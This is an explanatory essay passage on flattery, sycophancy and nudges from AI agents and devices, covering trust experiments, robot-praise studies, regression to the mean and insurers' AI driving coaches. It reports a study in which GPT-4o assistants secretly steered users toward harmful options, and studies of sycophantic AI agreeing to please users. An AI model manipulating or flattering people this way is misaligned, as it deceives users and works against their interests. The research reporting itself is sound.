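Changing sides lowered authenticity scores by 0.48 points for agents that paid compliments but raised them by 0.38 for neutral agents. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal but become suspicious when several arrive together, because the behaviour begins to look like a strategy. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun said that people can often recognise excessive flattery but find it much harder to detect quiet shifts of opinion in a neutral tone.

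The combination of compliments and agreement reduced trust indirectly, by making the agent seem less authentic, since people placed more trust in agents that seemed authentic. But compliments also made the agent feel more like a person, raising ratings of social presence from 3.56 to 4.10, and that went with higher trust. A compliment can therefore both help and harm trust. Both conclusions depend on statistical links between questionnaire answers. People may call an agent authentic because they already trust it, and the experiment can't rule this out.

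Sun and Wang also measured reactance, the resistance people feel when they're pressured. It was lower when the agent took their side, averaging 2.09 against 2.75. Praise had no reliable effect. However, the agent never asked anyone to do anything, so there was little pressure for compliments to reduce.

The experiment may also have been a weak test of compliments. People rated the complimentary agents 4.97 for how complimentary and friendly they were, and the neutral agents 4.81, a reliable but tiny difference. The conversations averaged about six minutes. Stronger praise over a longer period might have produced larger effects in either direction.

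*Sycophantic AI* and *Be Friendly, Not Friends* can both be right, because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval of people's own conduct, where disapproval hurts. Sun and Wang compared agreement with a balanced answer on a public question, and participants could see the agent abandon the balanced view it started with. Agreement seems to win trust as long as people don't notice that the machine is trying to please them, and compliments make them more likely to notice. The evidence that compliments alone create trust or liking is much weaker. A calm car that agrees with Dana's view of her own driving may therefore mislead her more than one that gushes.

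### From screens to household devices

Most of this evidence comes from people reading text on a screen, usually for a single session. Flattery from a household device could have a stronger or weaker effect. A voice may feel more like company than text does, and in Sun and Wang's experiment that feeling was associated with greater trust. But Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likeable with each conversation. People keep cars and fridges for years, which is long enough for any appeal that depends on novelty to fade.

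Owners also get many chances to learn how much a device's praise means. A participant in a six-minute chat can only guess whether the agent compliments everybody. After a few months, Dana may notice that her car praises the bad trips almost as often as the good ones, or Sam may tell her about hearing the same praise after a terrible drive. Finding out whether people notice, and whether they then trust the device less, would take an experiment lasting months in real homes and cars. It would also need to test devices that serve a company with something to sell, because none of the computers in these experiments did.

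## Whether praised users do what the device asks

A driver can enjoy her car's compliments and still ignore its suggestions. Only a few experiments with praising machines have recorded what people did after hearing the praise, and most of these tested whether people did more of what the machine praised, such as saving energy or exercising. There is much less evidence on whether praise makes people more likely to follow a largely unrelated suggestion, as when a car praises a driver's braking and then suggests the ring road.

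### A robot cat and a washing machine

The experiments closest to a praising appliance used a simulated washing machine. *The Power of Negative Feedback from an Artificial Agent* (Midden and Ham, 2014) describes four of them. The researchers asked participants to save energy while choosing the temperature, spin speed and other settings on a screen for tasks such as "wash four very dirty jeans". Some participants heard a comment on each choice from the iCat, a talking robotic cat's head made by Philips, with moving lips, eyes and eyebrows. It chose from six positive remarks, such as "fantastic", and six negative ones, such as "awful", according to how much energy the setting would use.

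In the first experiment, 33 people did ten washes each, either with the cat or with a meter that showed the electricity used. Those with the cat saved more, even though Midden had earlier found that adding a meter to a washing machine cut energy use by 18%. But people saved more after the cat criticised them than after it praised them.

The next experiment gave some people only praise and others only criticism. The cat might have done better than the meter simply because it passed judgement, so the researchers added a screen that turned green with a pleasant ring for thrifty settings and red with a buzzer for wasteful ones. The cat still beat the coloured screen, and criticism still beat praise. Some people seemed to use more energy after praise.

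Midden and Ham then varied the order of the washes for 120 people. Criticism had a bigger advantage over praise when similar washes followed each other, presumably because people could apply what they had just learned. They also asked 73 students either to save energy or to save energy and get the clothes clean. From one choice to the next, the students' energy score changed by an average of −0.16 after criticism and −0.05 after praise. Praise worked less well for students with both goals, while criticism worked about equally well for both groups.

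Midden and Ham suggest that praise leads people to think they have done enough to save energy, so they turn their attention to the clothes. If so, this is a serious problem for praise from appliances, because people run a washing machine to clean clothes rather than to save electricity.

The cat praised people only when they chose a thrifty setting, so its praise was not flattery. Even this honest praise seemed to have less effect than criticism, though part of that difference may not be real.

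### The flight instructor's mistake

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described teaching Israeli flight instructors that praise works better than punishment. One instructor objected that cadets usually did worse after he praised an excellent manoeuvre and better after he shouted at them for a terrible one. He was right about the pattern but wrong about the cause, which was regression to the mean. An excellent manoeuvre is partly good luck and a terrible one partly bad luck, so the next attempt tends to be closer to the cadet's average whatever the instructor does.

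The same thing can happen with washing machines. Suppose that a person's settings use 1.0 kilowatt-hours (kWh) on average, but vary from wash to wash. The best guess for the next setting is

next setting = average + r × (current setting − average)

where r measures how well one setting predicts the next, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If r is 0.5, a wasteful setting of 1.4 kWh will be followed by one of about 1.2, and a thrifty setting of 0.6 by one of about 0.8. A cat that says "awful" after the first and "fantastic" after the second will appear to have saved 0.2 kWh by criticising and wasted 0.2 by praising. The figures would be the same if someone had unplugged the cat. A wasteful setting also has more room to fall, since a person who has already picked the coldest, shortest wash can't save any more.

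Regression to the mean could affect Midden and Ham's results because criticism followed wasteful settings, praise followed thrifty ones, and they measured the change from each choice to the next. Giving some people only praise and others only criticism doesn't remove the problem, because the two kinds of remark still follow different kinds of setting. In the experiment with 73 students, energy use fell slightly even after praise, so regression can't be the only cause. But suppose everyone was saving 0.105 points per choice as they got used to the controls, and regression added 0.055 to the saving after wasteful settings and subtracted 0.055 after thrifty ones. Energy use would then change by −0.16 after criticism and −0.05 after praise, exactly as in the experiment, even if the cat's remarks had no effect.

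Other results are harder to explain by regression. It should affect people with a meter as much as people with a cat, so it doesn't explain why the cat did better. It should also be weaker when similar washes follow each other, because each setting then predicts the next more closely, but criticism had its biggest advantage in those washes. The gap between criticism and praise was also larger with the cat than with the meter or the coloured screen, and accounts differ on whether those two showed any gap. *A robot that says bad!* (2009), the first report of the two earliest experiments, reported one, but Midden and Ham later described it as not significant in the second experiment.

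Criticism from a robot probably does change what people do, but these experiments can't show how much better it works than praise. A fairer test would have the cat stay silent after a random half of the wasteful settings and a random half of the thrifty ones. If energy use fell by 0.2 kWh after silence and 0.3 kWh after "awful", the criticism itself would have saved 0.1 kWh.

### A smiley face on the electricity reading

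One field experiment comes close to that test. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and left messages on their doors. Each message gave the household's daily electricity use, the average for the neighbourhood and some tips for saving energy. For a random half of the households, the researchers also drew a face, which was happy if the household had used less than average and sad if it had used more. These were the changes in daily use about a week after the first message:

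| | Before | Change without a face | Change with a face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below-average users (happy face) | 10.4 kWh | +0.89 kWh | +0.24 kWh |
| Above-average users (sad face) | about 21 kWh | −1.22 kWh | −1.72 kWh |

When the message had no face on it, households with below-average energy use increased it, and those with above-average use reduced it. Schultz and colleagues think that people moved towards the average because they had learned what it was, and they call the increase among low users a boomerang effect. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, and the study had no untreated group for comparison because every household received a message.

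The effect of the smiley is easier to judge because the researchers assigned it at random. Regression to the mean should be the same with and without it, so the difference of 0.65 kWh among thrifty households, about 6% of their electricity use, came from either the smiley or chance. Schultz and colleagues conclude that the smiley eliminated the boomerang effect, because the increase was statistically significant only without it. Comparing the two groups directly is a stronger test, and the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.9 kWh on the difference, so chance could explain it. At the final reading, three weeks after a second message, the difference was 0.88 kWh, just larger than its margin of error, but this analysis left out 41 households that had crossed the average between messages.

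The sad face made a difference of 0.50 kWh, with an even larger margin of error. So there is no sign here that disapproval works better than approval, which is some reason to doubt that criticism is generally more effective. Praise also had a different purpose in the two studies. The washing-machine users were supposed to keep improving, but the thrifty households only had to carry on as they were. Without praise, they might have taken a below-average reading to mean that they could relax.

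In Schultz and colleagues' study, only households with below-average energy use received a smiley, so the praise was accurate. It came from researchers, on paper with a university logo, rather than from a machine. A smart meter or a fridge could easily display the same face, but the result wouldn't support showing it to every household.

### A speaker that praised on a timer

In *Can Digital Personal Assistants persuade people to exercise?*, Paay, Kjeldskov and colleagues (2022) tested praise that didn't depend on performance. They built a smart speaker called Ida and put it in a laboratory furnished as a living room, where it led 48 people through jumping jacks, lunges and two arm exercises. Participants could stop each exercise at any time by pressing a button on the speaker. They wore a fitness tracker and believed Ida was responding to their performance, but it spoke on a timer, starting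 eight seconds into each exercise.

Everyone did one exercise with each of four kinds of feedback, in varying combinations. Ida might praise them ("You are doing very well"), suggest that they try harder or go on for longer, play a fanfare and announce that they had reached a new level, or keep quiet. The averages were:

| | Silence | Praise | Suggestions | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions | 46.7 | 57.0 | 56.6 | 78.7 |
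| Time exercising (seconds) | 111 | 125 | 119 | 162 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 95 | 102 | 109 | 107 |
| Felt motivation (1 to 5) | 2.35 | 3.75 | 3.15 | 4.19 |

Praise made people feel much more motivated than silence did, and raised their heart rate by about 6 beats per minute. They also did 10 more repetitions and exercised for 14 seconds longer on average, but neither difference was statistically significant. People varied so much in how long they exercised that 48 participants may have been too few to detect a modest benefit. Still, the levels clearly increased both repetitions and time in the same experiment, while praise had at most a small effect on either. A company that judged its coach by asking users whether it motivated them would greatly overestimate how much more it made them exercise.

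Like the praise, the levels were uninformative because they depended only on the timer, but they gave people something to aim for. One participant decided to get to level 10, and another remembered thinking "one more". Praise offered no such target, and some people took it as a reason to stop. One of them said of Ida, "It makes me stop because she is actually satisfied." This is the effect Midden and Ham proposed, in which people treat praise as permission to relax, though a single interview remark can't show how common it is.

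Twenty-three participants liked the praise, especially those who considered themselves beginners, and 16 did not. Many thought it sounded insincere or even sarcastic. Some of it was false, because Ida complimented people on their high heart rate without using the tracker's readings. This was flattery under the functional definition, although anyone still exercising when Ida praised their persistence had earned that compliment.

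A second experiment with indiscriminate praise found no benefit. In *Influencing Human Performance*, Ahmed, Giuliani and Bremner (2024) recruited 200 people online to solve visual puzzles and analysed the results of 161. Some watched videos of a palm-sized robot that praised them after every three puzzles, whether or not their answers were right. Others saw the robot make encouraging gestures, read the same praise as text, or got instructions without feedback. Performance didn't differ significantly between the groups. The puzzles were easy, which left little room for improvement, and a robot in a video may have less influence than one in the room. Several participants also stopped early because they worked out that the robot was trying to make them solve more puzzles, so the praise may have had the opposite of its intended effect on them.

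None of these studies compared accurate and indiscriminate praise for the same task. They also differ in task, duration and source of praise, so their results don't establish that smileys worked because they were accurate or that Ida's compliments failed because they were not.

### Controlling and informational praise

Psychologists have studied human praise for much longer, and their main finding is that its effect depends on whether it feels like information or pressure. Informational praise tells people how well they did, while controlling praise also makes them feel they have to keep doing well. In one of the experiments that established this, the controlling praise was "Excellent, you should keep up the good work", while the informational praise gave people their scores and told them they were well above average.

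Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, combined 128 experiments on how rewards, including praise, affect intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something for its own sake. The usual test is to stop giving rewards, leave people free to do as they please, and see whether they return to the task. The review reports effects in units of Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals.

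Praise in general raised this free-choice behaviour by 0.33 standard deviations and people's reported interest in the task by 0.31, but it did not raise free-choice behaviour in children. In three experiments that compared informational and controlling praise with no feedback, informational praise raised motivation by 0.66 and controlling praise lowered it by 0.44. If motivation follows a bell curve, the average person who received informational praise was more motivated than about 75% of those who received no feedback, while the average person who received controlling praise was more motivated than only 33%. These estimates are uncertain because they come from so few experiments, and the true effect of controlling praise could plausibly be anywhere between −0.82 and −0.07.

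Deci and colleagues explain the difference by two psychological needs. Praise that shows people they are competent satisfies their need to feel competent, while praise that pressures them frustrates their need to feel that they are acting by choice. Other researchers dispute the review's finding that money and prizes reduce motivation, but a rival review, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, also found that praise increases motivation for interesting tasks.

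The distinction is awkward for flattering nudges, which by definition combine praise with a prompt. "Two hard brakes today, your lowest this month" is informational. "Great braking, Dana, you should keep that up" is controlling, although it sounds friendlier. Another experiment in the review used controlling praise similar to what a device might give when someone other than the user sets its goals. The experimenter told participants that most of the data so far had been unusable, but that they were performing well and their results would be useful if they carried on like that, which reminded them that somebody else needed them to perform. A car that praised Dana's driving and mentioned her insurer might have a similar effect.

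However, most participants in these experiments did puzzles and word games that they found interesting, and few people find gentle braking interesting. Controlling praise can't reduce intrinsic motivation much when there is little to begin with. The free-choice test also measures what people do after the rewards stop. So controlling praise could in principle work for as long as the device keeps giving it, and the harm would appear only when the driver switched the device off or bought another car.

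### Polite machines and likeable ones

If pressure is the problem, a device might get better results by being polite. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested this with 158 Americans. Participants imagined they were about to do something unwise, such as ordering fast food despite high blood pressure, and told a chatbot about it. The chatbot corrected them in one of three styles. The direct version told them what they should and shouldn't do, and the polite version asked whether they had considered an alternative. The third version was written to sound as if it had let its disapproval slip out and was correcting itself, with plenty of "um" and "I mean".

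Politeness reduced reactance. On a seven-point scale, people rated the threat to their freedom at 2.00 for the polite chatbot, 2.75 for the direct one and 2.83 for the one that let its disapproval slip. They also found the polite chatbot the most persuasive. Participants wrote that they would change their plans after 33% of the polite conversations, 11% of the direct ones and 22% of those in which the chatbot let its disapproval slip. Some people wanted to defy the direct chatbot even when they agreed with it. One wrote, "I don't want a technological parent." But many found the polite chatbot bland and easy to forget.

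These are stated intentions about imaginary dinners, and none of the chatbots praised anyone. The results support the idea that reactance makes people resist a device, but not the idea that compliments would reduce reactance. However, Cox and colleagues cite an experiment in which people exercised harder with an impolite robot coach than with a polite one. Ida's suggestions had a similar result. Participants told the speaker to shut up and found its suggestions less motivating than its praise. Their hearts still beat fastest during the suggestions, but not significantly faster than during praise.

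Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports a similar gap between liking an AI agent and following it. It describes four experiments in which Sidney Scott-Sharoni compared humanlike agents with robotic ones. In a trivia quiz, participants saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they thought the agent was, the less often they changed their answer. In moral decisions, such as what to do about a restaurant bill that was too low, participants liked the humanlike agent better but followed the robotic one more. In a game where players could cooperate or retaliate, people became less cooperative over time with the humanlike agent but not with the robotic one. In a self-driving car simulation, which is closest to Dana's situation, participants didn't consistently obey either agent.

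Scott-Sharoni attributes the pattern to automation bias, the tendency to regard machines as more objective than people. On this explanation, a warm personality reduces the authority a device has as a machine. The announcement gives no sample sizes, and a humanlike manner is not the same as praise. But the experiments cast doubt on the assumption that people comply more with a device because they like it, which is one of the main ways flattery is supposed to work.

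### Assistants with a hidden goal

In all these studies, the machine's goal was harmless or plainly visible. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave assistants secret goals that conflicted with the user's interests. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations, about either shopping (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional problems. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product whose subscription took its cost over the user's budget. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant running on GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

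A neutral assistant tried to help. A manipulative one had instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics, including charm and "pleasure induction", or trying to make the user feel good. This third assistant used pleasure induction in 30% of its replies about shopping and 46% of its replies about emotional problems, so there were many chances to see whether pleasing people helps to steer them.

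The hidden goal had a large effect. In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. In the shopping situations, they switched in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant, while the paper gives both 28% and 36% for the neutral one. Adding the tactics made almost no difference to these decisions. With the tactics, people's ratings moved somewhat further in the shopping situations but less far in the emotional ones.

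The comparison shows only that a list of tactics added little to what the model already did, so charm may still influence users. The manipulative assistant without the list was still told to consider each user's personality and weaknesses, and a model that tends to flatter could have been charming without any prompting. No one spent real money, either, and people may give up an imaginary fitness tracker more easily than one they intend to wear.

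Even so, this is the best evidence here on requests that serve somebody other than the user, and it suggests that an assistant's goal matters more than its tactics. Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. In the shopping situations, 13% of those with the plain manipulative assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29% of those whose assistant had the list of tactics. Sabour and colleagues don't test this difference, but it fits Sun and Wang's finding that people become suspicious when a machine seems to be trying too hard to please. A coffee chain that wanted Dana to take the ring road might do better to pay for a plain recommendation than for one that begins with a compliment.

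## Nudges, incentives and pressure in insurers' driving programmes

In a typical driving programme, a car insurer scores its customers' driving from telematics data, sends them messages about improving their scores and offers financial incentives based on the results. Every major American car insurer offers one, and one in four drivers in the country opts in, according to Penn Medicine. Any compliments come with scores, streaks, discounts and sometimes higher prices. Only some of these are nudges. The difference matters because a driver can ignore a nudge without losing money, but not a discount.

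### What counts as a nudge

The usual definition of a nudge comes from *Nudge*, a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Nudging Drivers to Safety* (Choudhary, Shunko and colleagues, 2019), a study of Indian drivers, quotes it at the start. A nudge is "any aspect of the choice architecture", meaning the way somebody has arranged and presented a choice, that changes behaviour "in a predictable way" without "forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". A large discount is therefore not a nudge. A nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". In Thaler and Sunstein's example, putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not.

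The last requirement needs more detail, because an influence can be hard to resist even when ignoring it carries no penalty. *Salvaging the Concept of Nudge* (2013), by the philosopher Yashar Saghai, argues that people can easily resist an influence if they are able to notice the pressure and hold back the response it triggers, and if nothing about the situation makes this difficult. A voice alert in heavy traffic might fail this test because the driver has no attention to spare. A flattering nudge might fail because Dana can notice a compliment without noticing that it is meant to get her onto the ring road.

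Suppose an insurer wants Dana to take the ring road. The car gives her information if it tells her that this route has two junctions instead of nine, and nudges her if it shows the route as the default. A dollar off her premium would be an incentive, and a warning that her premium will otherwise rise would be a threat. Information and nudges are the hardest to separate, because every fact has to be presented in some way. Choudhary and colleagues separate them by whether the message includes a call to act, so they count a trip score on its own as feedback, but a score with an instruction to beat a personal best as a nudge.

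In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the word "hypernudge" for prompts that software continually re-targets, using data about how each person has responded and about everyone else in the system. A fixed nudge, such as sweets beside a till, is the same for every customer, and people can learn to recognise it. With a hypernudge, the software can drop any wording they have learned to ignore and try another, so the series of messages may be hard to resist even if each one is easy to resist.

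### Sorting the parts of a programme

An invented programme for Dana might contain these parts:

| Part | Example | Type of influence | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken praise | "Lovely smooth drive, Dana" | Feedback, or a nudge if a prompt comes with it | None |
| Score | 88 out of 100 | Information, until a price depends on it | None at first |
| Streak | Seven days without a hard brake | Nudge, or an incentive if it earns a reward | Lost progress, perhaps a lost reward |
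| Discount | 20% off for a score above 85 | Incentive | The discount |
| Surcharge | 10% extra for a score below 60 | Threat | A higher premium |

Streak rewards concentrate the incentive at the end. If a driver earns $1 for each day without a hard brake, a lapse on any day costs her $1. If she instead earns $7 for seven such days in a row, a hard brake on the last day costs her all $7. This may make her more careful, but it also means that braking hard to avoid a dog costs her the most when she has almost completed the streak.

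Whether a price difference is a discount or a surcharge depends on the starting price. Suppose an insurer that charges everyone $1,200 a year raises its standard price to $1,500 and offers 20% off to drivers who accept monitoring and score well. A driver who enrols and scores well still pays $1,200. A driver who declines pays $300 more than before for the same cover, although the insurer has advertised only a discount.

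The programme becomes pressure when declining it, or scoring badly, costs more than the driver can reasonably afford. Depending on their income, the same programme can therefore be an incentive for one customer and pressure for another. Praise such as "Lovely smooth drive" is a pleasantry if nothing depends on the score, but if the score decides whether Dana can afford to drive to work, it is closer to an employer's appraisal. She may then hear it as the kind of controlling praise that lowered motivation in Deci and colleagues' review.

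### Discovery's driving instructor

Discovery Insure, a South African insurer, added an AI coach called Advanced Driving Instructor to its app in January 2026. The company already ran Vitality Drive, a programme that gives drivers points and cash back for safer driving. According to TechCentral, the system detects phone use by comparing the movement recorded by a tag in the car with that recorded by the driver's phone. If the two differ, the driver has probably picked up the phone. Discovery's chief executive, Robert Attwell, considers phone use the main cause of road accidents in South Africa.

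According to Discovery's entry in a collection of insurance innovations published by Qorus (2026), the coach's software groups the locations of past events to find "habit zones", places where a driver repeatedly does something risky. It also looks for general tendencies that develop over time. It then selects the behaviour whose change could reduce risk the most, and sets one goal with a deadline. In Goldstuck (2026), in *Signpost*, Attwell gives the example of a client who often uses a phone at a particular intersection. The client gets a goal about that intersection and a reward for meeting it.

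Machine learning selects the goal, approach and tone of each message, and a language model writes the words. The messages follow a framework of insight, motivation and action. A hypothetical message might tell a driver that she picked up her phone at the same junction three times last week, mention her children, and suggest putting the phone in the glovebox. If she has a habit zone for harsh braking or sharp cornering, a voice also warns her as she approaches it, though Discovery Insure clients can opt out of these alerts. The software reassesses her driving and chooses the next step.

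This closely resembles a hypernudge, with personalised payment added. Attwell told TechCentral that the wording varies with factors such as age, and that rewards can vary too, because people respond differently to the same reward. Tailoring rewards this way could mean paying more to drivers who need persuading than to those who would have braked gently anyway.

The rewards for individual goals are small. In the first cycle, Discovery offered 2.7 million rand (about $165,000) for 88,000 goals, or roughly $1.90 each. Vitality Drive offers more elsewhere, including up to 65% back on fuel from bp and Shell for clients who pay with a qualifying card from Discovery's own bank, according to a Discovery Insure help page. Discovery Insure's *Introducing Advanced Driving Instructor* (2026) lists reminders to swipe a Vitality Drive card at these partners' filling stations among the coach's "next-best-action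 goals". Following the reminders may save the client money but doesn't make anyone a safer driver, and they come from the same trusted coach that gives advice about braking.

### What the company's figures can show

By November, Discovery had sent more than 30 million coaching notifications, over 100 for every vehicle it insured in mid-2025. Malinga (2026), in *Discovery uses AI to reduce risky driving*, gives the company's results. Clients with goals reduced risky events by 3% to 10% across five behaviours: phone use, speeding, harsh braking, harsh acceleration and harsh cornering. Of those who achieved a goal, 68% kept up the improvement the following month. Streak goals, which require a client to meet a target over a set number of days, showed 3.7 times the improvement.

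Discovery also studied 5,000 drivers over four months with Johns Hopkins University and the consultancy Affective Mobility. Goldstuck reports that phone use fell by 9%, and harsh braking and acceleration by 5% each. The study generated 390,000 coaching messages, or about 78 per driver if everyone received them.

Neither Malinga's article nor Discovery's entry for Qorus mentions a control group of similar drivers without coaching, so some of the 3% to 10% improvement might have happened anyway. If drivers get goals after an unusually bad spell, their driving would improve somewhat through regression to the mean alone. Novelty could add to the effect, since newcomers to Discovery's programme typically remain aware of being observed for the first 30 days, and the company measured its first cycle of goals over 18 days. The study with Johns Hopkins deserves more weight if it compared coached drivers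 with uncoached ones than if it compared them only with their own past driving.

*One Feedback System Does Not Fit All* (2026), a small British study, describes 30 drivers who had 0.43 unsafe events per kilometre before receiving personalised reports and 0.23 while receiving them. In the three weeks after the reports stopped, the rate fell again, to 0.15. The drivers may have kept learning, or something other than the reports may have caused much of the decline. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations.

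Discovery's 68% figure also excludes everyone who missed the goal. Clients achieved 21% of goals in the first cycle, so if both rates applied to the same goals, about 14% of goals would have led to an improvement that lasted into the next month. Clients who used the app daily had a 49% higher rate of achieving goals, but that may be because careful drivers are keener on the app. The streak result is similarly weak because Malinga gives neither the improvement from ordinary goals nor how Discovery chose who got streaks.

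Qorus mentions tones and styles "designed for maximum impact", but neither it nor Malinga quotes any of the coach's messages. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the coach compliments drivers, let alone how much its praise depends on how they drive. Clients gave the coach 3,100 thumbs up and 290 thumbs down in the first cycle, which suggests that most of those who voted liked it. That may not mean they drove better, since the speaker Ida's praise raised people's motivation much more clearly than their exercise. The British system would be easier to audit, because fixed rules select the incidents and advice, and the language model only rephrases the draft.

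Discovery could run a much better test at little cost. Between 45% and 50% of its clients receive a goal in any month. If the company chose those clients by lottery, the rest would form a control group. It could also remove compliments from a random half of the messages and see whether the recipients drove differently.

### Evidence from other drivers

Choudhary and colleagues tested nudges with 1,069 drivers in India, using a telematics app. Drivers in three groups received messages comparing their latest trip score with their personal best, personal average or previous score, depending on the group. The messages encouraged drivers who had beaten the reference score to keep progressing and prompted the others to beat it. A control group received no nudges.

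Messages about a driver's personal best or average raised scores by about 18% of a standard deviation, a small but useful gain from messages that cost almost nothing. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical trip by a nudged driver would beat about 57% of trips by drivers in the control group. The researchers also report nearly 1.8 more years between accidents, but their industry partner estimated this figure from the change in scores.

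Comparing drivers with their previous trip had no such effect. The published version of *Nudging Drivers to Safety* attributes this to how much single trips vary. One lucky trip can set a target that the driver will probably miss next time, while an average changes slowly. Choudhary and colleagues also estimated that matching the type of nudge to each driver would increase the effect by about 11%, from roughly 0.18 to 0.20 standard deviations. This gain is small, but they used only two traits, average performance and how often drivers sought feedback, whereas Discovery's system has far more data.

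The evidence is mixed on whether simple feedback improves driving. Choudhary and colleagues cite their earlier finding that it made driving worse on average. Cambridge Mobile Telematics found the opposite when it compared about 325 drivers who could see scores, trip maps and leaderboards with about 370 who knew the app was monitoring them but got no feedback. Feedback reduced hard braking per hour by about 15%, and the reduction lasted throughout the study. The company sells this kind of technology, helped develop Discovery's tag and is partly owned by Discovery. Still, both groups knew they were being monitored, so monitoring alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

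An American trial casts doubt on Discovery's policy of setting one goal at a time. AAA Foundation's *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (2025) compared standard insurance messages with goals focused on one behaviour and goals that drivers chose themselves. Penn Medicine reports that speeding fell by up to 13%, and hard braking and rapid acceleration by up to 25%. Drivers kept up their better habits after the incentives ended. But the three groups improved by similar amounts, although the researchers had expected a difference. So far there is no sign that insurers get better results by choosing the goal than by letting drivers choose it, though a larger trial might reveal one.

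All three groups received both feedback and incentives, so the trial can't show how much the money contributed. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied a programme whose main attraction was money. A major American insurer tracked volunteers for a short period in exchange for a possible discount on later premiums. These drivers became 30% safer while the insurer monitored them. They had reason to take extra care during that time, since a good record could save them money.

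Jin and Vasserman also found that safer drivers were more likely to volunteer. This can distort comparisons between drivers who enrol and those who don't. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are careful and make 5 claims a year per 100 drivers, while the other half make 10. If 80% of the careful drivers and 20% of the others enrol, enrolled drivers will make 6 claims per 100 and the rest 9. The programme will appear to have cut claims by a third even if no one has changed how they drive.

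The same problem affects two of Discovery's claims. Attwell credits Vitality Drive with an 80% reduction in accident fatality rates, and notes that clients with a higher status in the programme have fewer and less severe accidents. The status system may well identify people who already drove well, so the comparison doesn't show how many drivers the programme improved. Swift (2026) reports in *Ageas motor head unconvinced telematics improves behaviour* that senior underwriters disagree about how much telematics influences drivers.

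### The case for the insurers

Safer driving protects passengers, cyclists and people in other cars as well as the driver, and the benefit is immediate. Attwell contrasts this with exercise, which brings its benefits over many years. Drivers tend to overestimate their ability, so a score can correct a mistake they would not have noticed. Jeffrey Ebert, who led the American trial, estimates that if everyone enrolled in such a programme, the United States could have 300,000 fewer crashes and 100,000 fewer injuries. The reduction in crashes would be up to 5% of the country's total of more than 6 million, assuming that reluctant drivers responded as well as the trial's participants.

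Insurers and drivers can both gain financially. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of Jin and Vasserman's work, reports that the programme lowered volunteers' premiums and raised the company's profits. Drivers judged safe may save as much as 30% or 40%, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*. A careful 19-year-old can use the data to avoid a price based on how other 19-year-olds drive. An insurer also has a direct interest in preventing crashes because it pays for them, unlike an advertiser that wants Dana to stop for coffee.

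Enrolment is voluntary, and Jin and Vasserman's results suggest that customers do refuse. Many were so reluctant to be monitored that the insurer had to offer large discounts, which limited its profit. In the researchers' model, monitoring still produced large overall welfare gains, but forcing the insurer to make its monitoring data portable left consumers worse off, because the company had less reason to collect the data and monitored fewer drivers.

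Insurers can also defend the praise. AAMI (2026), an Australian insurer that gave drivers badges and prizes in a free driving test, argues that safe driving "deserves acknowledgement, not just correction". Jake Nelson of the American motoring organisation AAA (2025) credits positive reinforcement for the habits that lasted after the trial. Accurate praise gives good drivers recognition they rarely get from the police or other motorists.

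### Drivers who can't decline and safe trips that score badly

Even when enrolment is voluntary, a programme can raise the price of staying out. In the invented example with careful and less careful drivers, suppose each claim costs $10,000 and premiums only cover claims. Everyone pays $750 before the programme starts. Afterwards, enrolled drivers pay $600 and the others pay $900. A careful driver who declines because she values her privacy now pays $900, although her expected claims cost $500. Her premium rose because other careful drivers left the group that the insurer prices her with, not because the insurer imposed a surcharge on her.

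A wealthy driver can pay the extra $150 to keep their driving private, but someone who needs a car for work and is behind on the rent may have no real choice. Grieve reports in *To Save Money on Insurance, Drivers Are Agreeing to ‘Incredibly Intrusive’ Monitoring* that rapidly rising premiums are leading more people to consider these programmes. The large discounts in Jin and Vasserman's study partly answer this concern, because they show that an insurer may have to pay well for consent. But drivers under the most financial pressure are likely to accept the smallest discount, and they may get nothing if the insurer then decides they are high-risk.

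Scores can also penalise people who drive well. Hill (2024) lists late-night driving alongside speeding, phone use and slamming on the brakes as behaviours that scores reflect. A nurse who drives home carefully at two in the morning can lose points because of the hour. An insurer can defend the penalty as pricing if night trips lead to more claims, however carefully she drives. But the penalty is useless as coaching, because she can't avoid it without changing her shifts. If the programme based praise on the same score, it would overlook her and praise a worse driver who works office hours.

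A single emergency, such as Dana's hard brake for the dog, matters less when a score averages hundreds of trips, but drivers on streets full of children and dogs will have more emergencies. They may also be unable to contest their scores. Hill reports that a driving score is harder for people to see than a credit score, and some owners of General Motors cars didn't realise the company was sharing their driving data.

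An insurer could remove much of the pressure by coaching drivers without using their scores to set prices. Some of the safety benefit should remain, because drivers in Choudhary and colleagues' study improved after receiving simple messages, without being paid to. But the insurer could no longer use the scores to charge safer drivers less and riskier drivers more, so it would lose part of the profit that Jin and Vasserman found.

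## Dark patterns and assistants that sell

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices that benefit the provider but go against the users' own interests or intentions. An insurer that coaches Dana to brake gently is also helping to keep her safe, but a company that sells subscriptions through her car can use the same defaults, reminders and compliments to sell her something she would be better off without.

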